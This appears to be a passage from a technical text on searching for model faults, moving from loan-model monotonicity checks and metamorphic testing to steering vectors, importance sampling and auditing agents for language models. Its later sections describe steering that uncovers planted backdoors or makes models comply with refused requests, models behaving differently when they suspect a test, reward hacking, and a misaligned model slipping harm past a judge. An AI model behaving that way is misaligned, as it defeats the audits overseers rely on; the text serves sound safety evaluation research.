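The bank can correct for group size without further queries. It repeatedly draws 116 of the larger loans' 884 stored utilities at random and records the highest in each draw, which shows what maximum is normal for a group of that size. Suppose five of the larger loans score above the small-loan maximum. About 49 per cent of the random draws would include none of those five, so the small loans' maximum would be ordinary for a group of 116.

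The opposite result, in which a small loan had the highest utility of all 1,000, would not be conclusive either, because it would happen by chance 12 per cent of the time. Comparing the medians, or the share of loans above some threshold, would reveal a general difference much sooner.

### When a new applicant's curve shrinks to a point

The search can also miss faults in new data because of the limits on how far a curve may run. Inouye and colleagues set these limits from the training data, using the range of each feature and a density threshold. In the loan example, the training data contain no amount of 1,000 or less, so a curve kept within these limits can't reveal faults at those amounts.

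If a new applicant wants to borrow 800 marks, the amount is outside the training range. Lengthening the loan doesn't change the amount, so the only admissible distance in that direction is zero. The curve is a single point, which is trivially monotone and has zero utility. The same happens for age and every other feature except the amount. In a search that changes one feature at a time, at least 696 of the 812 curves for the 116 small loans would be single points.

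The remaining curves would mostly test the network on larger loans. If the largest training loan is 18,000 marks, the amount curve for this applicant runs from 800 to 18,000, and about 99 per cent of it lies above 1,000. A search with these limits would find few problems on small loans, no matter how badly the network performed on them.

This may have affected the published comparison, depending on which loans set the limits. The documentation for Inouye and colleagues' released code states that the curve module sets its bounds "based on a training dataset". Anyone relying on the result should check the notebook for this experiment, `figure-domain-mismatch-loan.ipynb`, to see whether that dataset holds the 884 larger loans or all 1,000.

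The density threshold can have the same effect on any applicant who is unlike the training data, even if each feature is within its range. The applicants least like the training data then get the shortest curves and the best scores. Fitting the ranges and the density to the old and new applications together avoids this and requires no labels. Every new applicant then meets the threshold, because the threshold is the lowest density among all the applicants.

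Pooling also has a drawback, which is that the two groups' curves overlap heavily, because every applicant's amount curve now covers nearly the whole range of loan sizes, wherever it starts. To find out how the network behaves on small loans, the bank should also run the search with amounts limited to 1,000 or less. For both searches, it should report how many curves have nonzero length.

### Errors that leave the utility unchanged

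Even a thorough search can't detect some serious errors. Suppose a fault adds 0.3 to every score. The applicant whose scores at five incomes were 0.20, 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70 now gets 0.50, 0.80, 0.60, 0.90 and 1.00. The curve has the same dip, so its utility for non-monotonicity is still 0.004.

This holds whenever adding a constant $c$ to an acceptable curve gives another acceptable curve, as it does for flat lines, straight lines, rising curves and curves of limited slope. Writing $h' = h - c$,

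$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\int_a^b \big(f(x_0+tv)+c-h(t)\big)^2dt \;=\; \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\int_a^b \big(f(x_0+tv)-h'(t)\big)^2dt.$$

The best-fitting curve moves up with the model, so it doesn't reveal the error. Some contrast utilities have the same weakness. If the second model is the first with the recorded race flipped, both scores rise by 0.3 and the gap between them stays the same. A separately built second model would reveal the error, unless it had the same error.

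Such an error can be expensive. Under the cost table for the German data, approving a bad loan costs five times as much as refusing a good one, so the bank should lend only if the probability of repayment exceeds five sixths. An applicant whose true probability is 0.6 now scores 0.9 and gets the loan. Approving the loan has an expected cost of $0.4 \times 5 = 2$, compared with 0.6 for refusing it. The bank would make this mistake with many applicants even though the model passed every test for monotonicity.

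A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 also passes, although it is useless. So does a model that was accurate until a recession made all borrowers less likely to repay. The recession can leave the applications and the model's outputs unchanged, in which case the search returns the same curves as before.

A high utility doesn't prove a fault either, and labels can't always show directly whether there is one. If an applicant's score dips when their income rises from 2,500 to 3,000, nobody can observe whether that person would have repaid with the higher income. The bank can only compare real borrowers who resemble the two versions of the applicant. With 200 borrowers at each income and about 70 per cent of them repaying, the difference in repayment rates has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm or rule out a drop of 20 points, but not a drop of five.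 If the bank has no such borrowers, it has to rely on the judgement of someone who knows the business.

### The test oracle problem

Software engineers have long faced the same difficulty. In their terms, a test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output for a given input is correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the oracle problem as arising when the expected output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. For a loan model, the natural oracle is the repayment record, which is available only years after the model's output.

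Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing as one response in 1998. The tester checks a relation between the outputs for related inputs, instead of checking each output on its own. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a squaring function. A tester may not know the square of a long number, but does know that $x$ and $-x$ must have the same square. The tester can therefore use one relation to check the function on any number of automatically generated inputs.

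In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big).$$

Metamorphic testing checks that when two inputs are related in one way, their outputs are related in another. For a loan model, the rule might be that if $x_2$ is the same application as $x_1$ with a higher income, then $f(x_2) \ge f(x_1)$. A search for non-monotone curves is thus a form of metamorphic testing. A response curve with 50 incomes tests 1,225 pairs using 50 queries. Most metamorphic testing counts how many tests fail, while the joint search looks for the worst failure and measures its size.

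The exact wording of the relation matters. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* distinguishes weak monotonicity, where all other features stay fixed, from strong monotonicity, where they may differ in any way. Under the strong version, an applicant with a higher income can never score lower than one with a lower income, whatever their debts. Few lenders would want that. A single-feature response curve tests only the weak version.

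When every correct program must satisfy a relation, a violation shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. If the score is 0.50 at an income of 2,500 and 0.30 at 3,000, the first score may be too high, the second too low, or both may be wrong.

### How often metamorphic tests miss wrong answers

Only labelled data can show how often such tests miss errors. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests on three language models, all released by mid-2024. The tests used 36 of the 191 relations collected from earlier work, such as the relation that paraphrasing a text should not change the model's answer about it. The models violated the relation in 18 per cent of tests on average, but the rate ranged from zero to 80 per cent depending on the relation.

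Because the researchers used labelled datasets, they could also check whether the model's answer to the original, unchanged input was right. The rounded shares of all tests were:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The model's original answer was wrong in about 37 per cent of tests, but the relation exposed the error in only 10 per cent of all tests. In the other tests with wrong answers, the model usually gave a similar wrong answer to the changed input, much as the loan model with 0.3 added to every score is consistently wrong. Passing was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right. When the relation held, 34 per cent of original answers were still wrong, compared with 37 per cent overall. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because some questions had several good answers and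 the dataset listed only one.

The 11 per cent in the lower left are errors that the labels did not reveal. The model's original answer was right, so it would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, but its answer changed when it should not have.

Three of the researchers then examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62 per cent to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the text too much or too little. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", so a different answer was hardly evidence of a fault. A loan model avoids this problem because a program can change an income and compare two scores exactly. False alarms then come mainly from wrong expectations, such as that the score should rise with age.

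### Comparing systems with each other

Differential testing runs several systems on the same input and looks for disagreement. The contrast utility does this along a response curve. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes how the approach uncovered a wrong translation in a software migration that had already passed its checks. The testers had tried a second model only to save money, and it disagreed with the first on one unit of the software. They treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely and agreement as weak evidence of correctness.

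A much larger comparison supports the first half of that advice. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve leading models more than 300,000 generated requests that forced a choice between two values, such as task adherence and business optimisation. The requests had no correct answers. The researchers scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores across models.

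Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. At least one model failed on 23.9 per cent of randomly chosen requests, but on 82.1 per cent of requests where the five strongly disagreed. Part of that increase is unsurprising, since five different responses offer more chances to break a rule than five similar ones. The share of requests on which all five failed also rose, from 1.1 to 5.1 per cent, although more varied responses should be more likely to include an acceptable one. They traced many of these cases to contradictions and ambiguities in the rules. If every model violates a lender's expectation for the same applicants, the lender should likewise question that expectation.

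The check was uncertain, because any two of the three language models that acted as judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time.

Agreement between models is weak evidence because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.8, the forecasts of two equally accurate models typically differ by less than half as much as they would if their errors were independent. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises every good forecaster gives them all the same error.

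A second model can still help to rank cases for review. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how improbable a second language model finds the first one's answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$, the score is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_2(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big),$$

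where $p_2$ is the second model's probability. The first model can be a black box, since the formula uses only its answer. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 73 per cent of the time on average. The first model's own uncertainty managed 59 per cent, where guessing gives 50. On some questions about supplied texts, however, the first model's uncertainty was the better guide.

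### Using a few labels well

A bank that can obtain a few labels must choose which cases to label. Cho and colleagues suggest having people label the inputs on which a model violates a relation. In their data, the model's original answer was wrong on about 48 in 100 of these inputs, compared with 37 in 100 inputs chosen at random. The gain is modest, and a bank that labelled only these inputs would never examine cases in which the model's answers are consistent but wrong.

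A small random sample of outcomes can reveal the broadest errors. Suppose the model predicts an average repayment probability of 0.9 for new customers, but only 60 per cent of them repay. With 25 random outcomes, the observed repayment rate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the gap of 0.3 would be about three standard errors. The bank may not have to wait two years for this evidence, because missed payments in the first few months are an early but imperfect sign of default. The same 25 outcomes would provide almost no evidence about a score that dips between two incomes for a few applicants, so the bank should also send the highest-scoring curves to a reviewer.

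## Searching for directions and prompts in language models

A language model takes a text, called a prompt, and continues it one token at a time. A checker can raise an applicant's income by 100 but can't move a prompt a small distance, because there is nothing halfway between one word and another. Small changes are possible inside the model, which represents each token by several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates them in dozens of layers. Researchers can add a fixed vector to the activations at one layer and let the model continue from there. They call it a steering vector because it changes what the model writes without changing the prompt or retraining the model.

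The parts of a joint search then have rough counterparts:

| Loan model | Language model |
|---|---|
| Data point (an application) | Prompt |
| Direction | Steering vector scaled to length 1 |
| Distance $t$ from the data point | Strength with which the vector is added |
| Utility measure | Change in later activations, or a judge's score |

This is only an analogy, because Inouye and colleagues did not study language models in their 2020 paper, and their method treats the model as a black box, whereas steering requires access to the model's internals.

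### Steering vectors built from examples

Most steering vectors start from a behaviour that someone already has in mind. The standard recipe, contrastive activation addition, uses $N$ pairs of texts, of which $x_i^+$ shows the behaviour and $x_i^-$ does not. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations at the chosen layer, the vector is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big].$$

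For honesty, a pair might consist of the question "Is the sky often blue?" followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. Adding the vector while the model answers new questions should make honest answers more likely.

Steering vectors often have the opposite of their intended effect. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours from 250 pairs each and tested them on 500 other multiple-choice questions per behaviour. The vector made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour. The average effect was positive, so the average alone hides these reversals, just as a partial dependence plot hides curves that slope in opposite directions.

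The reversals were more common when the individual differences $h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)$ pointed in many directions, since their average then represents none of them well. Overlap between the two sets of activations was another warning sign. In a master's thesis on the same data, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures this by projecting the activations onto the line between the two averages and calculating

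$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each set along that line. A higher $d'$ went with more reliable steering. More data would probably not have rescued the unreliable vectors, because for most behaviours the vector had almost stopped changing after 150 pairs.

All these tests used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, but the general problem persists. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) lists concepts, prompt templates, datasets and layers among the things that steering depends on.

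### Mack and Turner's search without labels

A contrastive vector can't uncover a behaviour that nobody thought to write examples of. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, dropped the examples and searched for any vector with a large effect on the model's later computation. Let $z_t(\theta)$ be the activations at token position $t$ in a later layer when the vector $\theta$ is added at an earlier one. In its simplest form, for a single prompt, their objective is

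$$\max_{\|v\|=1}\;\sum_t \big\|z_t(Rv) - z_t(0)\big\|^2.$$

In one illustration, the researchers add the vector at layer 6 and measure the change at layer 10. The search needs no labels or description of the behaviour. It can follow the gradient uphill because the researchers have the model's weights.

The objective scores the model at one fixed distance $R$ instead of along a whole response curve, so the results depend heavily on $R$. A very short vector changes nothing of interest, and a very long one produces gibberish. Mack and Turner found that most of the prompts they tried had an intermediate length at which the model wrote fluent text that differed from its normal answer.

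They also wanted many vectors, not just the one with the highest score, which would reveal only one fault. Each random starting point can lead the search to a different peak, and they can require every new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. But different vectors aren't guaranteed to produce different behaviours. When Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviour from differently worded prompts, some pairs were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity of 0.07), yet vectors from the different wordings steered about equally well.

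Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors for Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat on a single prompt. Most only reworded the model's normal answer, but Mack and Turner singled out four as interesting. One of these made the model treat ambiguous questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. When asked "How can I tame a cat?", it recommended feeding the cat raw fish in the game. A vector trained on one arithmetic problem made a much smaller model reason step by step, and the model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11 to 63 per cent.

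The method also exposed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model is trained to show when a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers had trained a backdoor into a small model, and a search on a prompt without the trigger brought out the behaviour. The method failed on subtler backdoors. Steering vectors can also make models comply with requests they normally refuse.

These results show that the search can find real and unexpected behaviour, but not how often it does. Mack and Turner evaluated it mostly by reading the steered model's answers and talking to it, and left measures of diversity and fluency for later work.

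### Why random vectors do so little

Random vectors of the same length mostly left the normal answer unchanged or reworded it. Mack and Turner report the subjective impression that changing the length of the random vectors never produced fluent but meaningfully different text.

Geometry partly explains this. Models with about seven billion parameters often have 4,096 activations per token. In that many dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ along any particular direction. If a behaviour depends on one direction, a random vector would have to be about 64 times as long as a vector pointing in that direction to push the model equally far along it. At that length, its components in the other directions may well reduce the text to gibberish. So a learned vector that changes later layers at a modest length must point in a direction those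 layers respond to.

### A cheaper search and a warning about sensitive directions

For very short vectors, the search becomes a standard problem in linear algebra. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the later activations change with the earlier ones. Then $z(Rv) - z(0) \approx RJv$, and the objective becomes

$$R^2\,v^\top J^\top J\,v.$$

The direction with the largest effect is the top right singular vector of $J$. A program can find it by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by $J^\top J$ and rescaling the result to length 1. If this direction has three times the effect of the next strongest, each multiplication increases the ratio of their components ninefold, so an equal mixture of the two becomes 81 to 1 after two rounds.

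Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, computed several such vectors in roughly 15 passes through the model. They compared them with Mack and Turner's vectors and with contrastive ones on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour. Both kinds of layer-to-layer vector steered more strongly than contrastive vectors and carried over better from one set of questions to another. Mack and Turner's method did modestly better than theirs when a judge scored whole answers, but took far more computation. Ayyub and Strand also found that steering works most easily on prompts to which the model could respond in clearly different ways.

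A vector trained on a single example can generalise even when the search has a specific target. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors trained to make one chosen sentence more or less likely after one prompt. These vectors also changed related behaviour, such as inventing information, on many other inputs.

However, the directions a model is most sensitive to need not correspond to any coherent behaviour. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied how the probability of a chosen first word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, curves as the steering vector changes. They identified the 15 directions with the sharpest curvature and steered with only the part of a contrastive vector that lay along them. They tested three models, four behaviours and three layers of each model, for 36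 combinations in all. In every combination, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on between 53 and 100 per cent of the test prompts.

With 100 test prompts, a rate of 53 per cent is indistinguishable from chance. A rate near 100 per cent is consistent enough that subtracting the vector should produce the intended behaviour, but in a further experiment Azizi and colleagues found that these directions disrupted control whichever sign they used. Removing the sharp part improved the contrastive vector in all 25 tests on longer text, even though that part made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length.

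Whether the most sensitive direction is worth finding depends on the utility used in the search. Azizi and colleagues measured the curvature of one word's probability, whereas Mack and Turner measure the total change in a later layer over a fixed distance. Ayyub and Strand tested vectors based on Mack and Turner's principle and found that they transferred well.

### States that no prompt produces

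A steered state may never occur in ordinary use, because users can only type prompts. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt at all. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and each produces only a finite number of points in the space of activations. To match a prompt, a steering vector would have to move one of these points exactly onto another, which has probability zero for random and contrastive vectors. Even if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely breaks at the next.

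The theorem is limited because it concerns only exact equality. Adding a billionth to one activation would very likely also create a state that no prompt produces, but it would hardly change the model's answer. A checker needs to know whether some prompt produces a state close enough to cause the same behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work.

Their experiments partly answer this. In three small models, they tried to reconstruct prompts from activations one token at a time. This worked for normal activations but failed at the first token for every steered one. The prompt that came closest to the steered activations was usually the original, which produced the normal answer. They also gave one model prompts containing up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. With 32 or more examples, the model began to behave as if steered, yet its activations moved further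 from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Different internal states can therefore lead to similar behaviour, so a prompt might still produce the steered behaviour even if no prompt can reproduce the steered activations.

The backdoor that Mack and Turner found is another example, since a prompt containing the trigger was certain to produce the same behaviour without steering. When a vector reveals behaviour that nobody planted, the checker has to search for such a prompt. Until they find one, the result applies only to people who can alter the model's activations.

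### Estimating how often the unmodified model misbehaves

Angell and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their reweighted estimates describe the unmodified model, and the steered model only proposes answers. Let $p(x\mid c)$ be the probability of answer $x$ to prompt $c$ under the unmodified model, $q(x\mid c)$ its probability under the steered model, and $h(x)$ a judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ answers from the steered model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is

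$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i).$$

This technique is called importance sampling. For example, a model might give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and its steered version once in five. If every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under steering, each one counts as $1/2{,}000$ of an answer. About 100 of 500 steered answers will be harmful, so the estimated rate is $100/2{,}000/500 = 0.0001$, which matches the unmodified model's true rate. If the researchers drew 500 answers from the unmodified model instead, they would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing any harmful answer.

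In this ideal case, ordinary sampling would need more than a million answers to be equally precise. In practice, the number of answers needed fell only 10- to 20-fold, because the weights vary. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If steering makes each of 100 tokens 5 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes $1.05^{100}$, or about 130, times as likely. A few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

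Angell and colleagues reduce this variation by blending the steered model's token probabilities with the unmodified model's. They can also switch back to the unmodified model after the first few tokens, so that later tokens don't affect the weight. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point together, using a tenth of the prompts in their main test. The strongest steering may produce answers that the unmodified model would almost never write, so it isn't necessarily the best. A search for the most harmful answer would not rule out such answers.

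The result estimates how likely a harmful answer is, which a maximum can't do. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. Drawing 10,000 random answers to each request produced at least one harmful answer for 74 per cent of the requests. The highest verdict for each request in that 74 per cent is 1, whether the model misbehaves once in ten tries or once in 10,000. The difference matters to a company with many users, because a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, would lead to an average of one harmful answer a day.

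For most requests, the estimates agreed well with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and the method also worked for flattery and made-up facts. It can miss a kind of harm that the steered model rarely produces. If half the harmful answers are of that kind, a moderately sized sample will probably include none of that half, and the estimate will be about half the true probability. The researchers tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

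### Auditing agents that write the prompts

A search over prompts alone needs no access to the model's internals. Without that access there is no gradient to follow, and there are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so researchers use another language model to write prompts. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which an "auditor" model holds conversations with the model under test, playing the users and simulating any software tools. A "judge" model then scores each transcript for behaviour such as deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests.

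In Petri, researchers supply hypotheses about how a model might misbehave, and the auditor explores them over several turns without a single formula to maximise. The judge's score serves as the utility measure when someone sorts the transcripts by it and reads the highest-scoring ones first. This search is less systematic than one over a loan model's features, but it can find behaviour that emerges only in a long exchange.

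The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri's first tests covered 14 leading models and found problems including deception and whistleblowing. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to stop models recognising that they are being tested. Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, when an independent nonprofit took over Petri's development (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

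A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in real use, or just differently. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how realistic Petri's transcripts seem compared with real ones. They gave the auditor instructions, tool descriptions and code from deployed systems. In audits for reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, the share of comparisons in which the audit seemed the more realistic of the two rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about earlier audits for reward hacking, but a model might be more careful about deception when it suspects a test.

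### How a search can exploit the judge's errors

The checker scores a loan model's response curve with a formula, so the same curve always gets the same score. A language model acting as judge makes mistakes, and searching for high scores favours cases where the judge mistakenly gives a high score.

The judge's errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 conversations contain real deception, and the judge catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. About 100 of the roughly 109 flagged conversations will be false alarms. False alarms also inflate estimates of probability. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate will be about 0.0011, eleven times too high. Importance sampling doesn't correct this, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer.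 Angell and colleagues accept that their judge is a source of error.

When the judge gives graded scores, its errors inflate the highest score more as the search grows. If every conversation is harmless and deserves 2 points out of 10, but the judge's random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 5.2 among 1,000 conversations and about 6.4 among 100,000. The larger search appears to have found a worse fault, although there is none.

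Scoring the top transcripts again removes this kind of inflation because random errors don't repeat, but it doesn't remove systematic errors. If the judge mistakes a fictional character's lies for deception by the model, an auditor that aims for high scores may end up asking for stories about liars, and a second scoring will give the same result. A different judge model may help, but language models often share mistakes, so a person still has to read the transcripts that matter most. Reading them doesn't help when the judge misses harmful behaviour. Angell and colleagues point out that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that the judge fails to notice, and a search guided by that judge would miss it too.

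### Searching over prompts and vectors together

None of these works optimises the prompt and the steering vector together. Mack and Turner hold the prompts fixed and search for vectors. When they use several prompts, they add up the changes each vector causes, which favours vectors that work on many prompts over one that has an extreme effect on a single prompt. Angell and colleagues choose one steered model and use it for all their requests. Petri varies the conversation but doesn't change the activations.

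A simple joint search would run the vector search on every prompt in a fixed list $D$ and keep the highest score:

$$\max_{c\in D}\;\max_{\|v\|=1}\;U(c,v).$$

Running the Jacobian method on 100 prompts with one pair of layers would take around 1,500 passes through the model, which is feasible. Comparing the scores is harder because a sum over token positions grows with the length of the prompt. A 200-token prompt would score ten times as high as a 20-token prompt even if the vector changed every position equally. Averaging over positions would solve this, much as rescaling the interval did for incomes and ages.

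The strength of the vector is also hard to set, because a strength that gives fluent text on one prompt may give gibberish on another, and the gibberish could well score higher. The checker could use a judge to reject incoherent answers, but the search would then favour prompts and vectors that produce incoherent answers the judge wrongly accepts.
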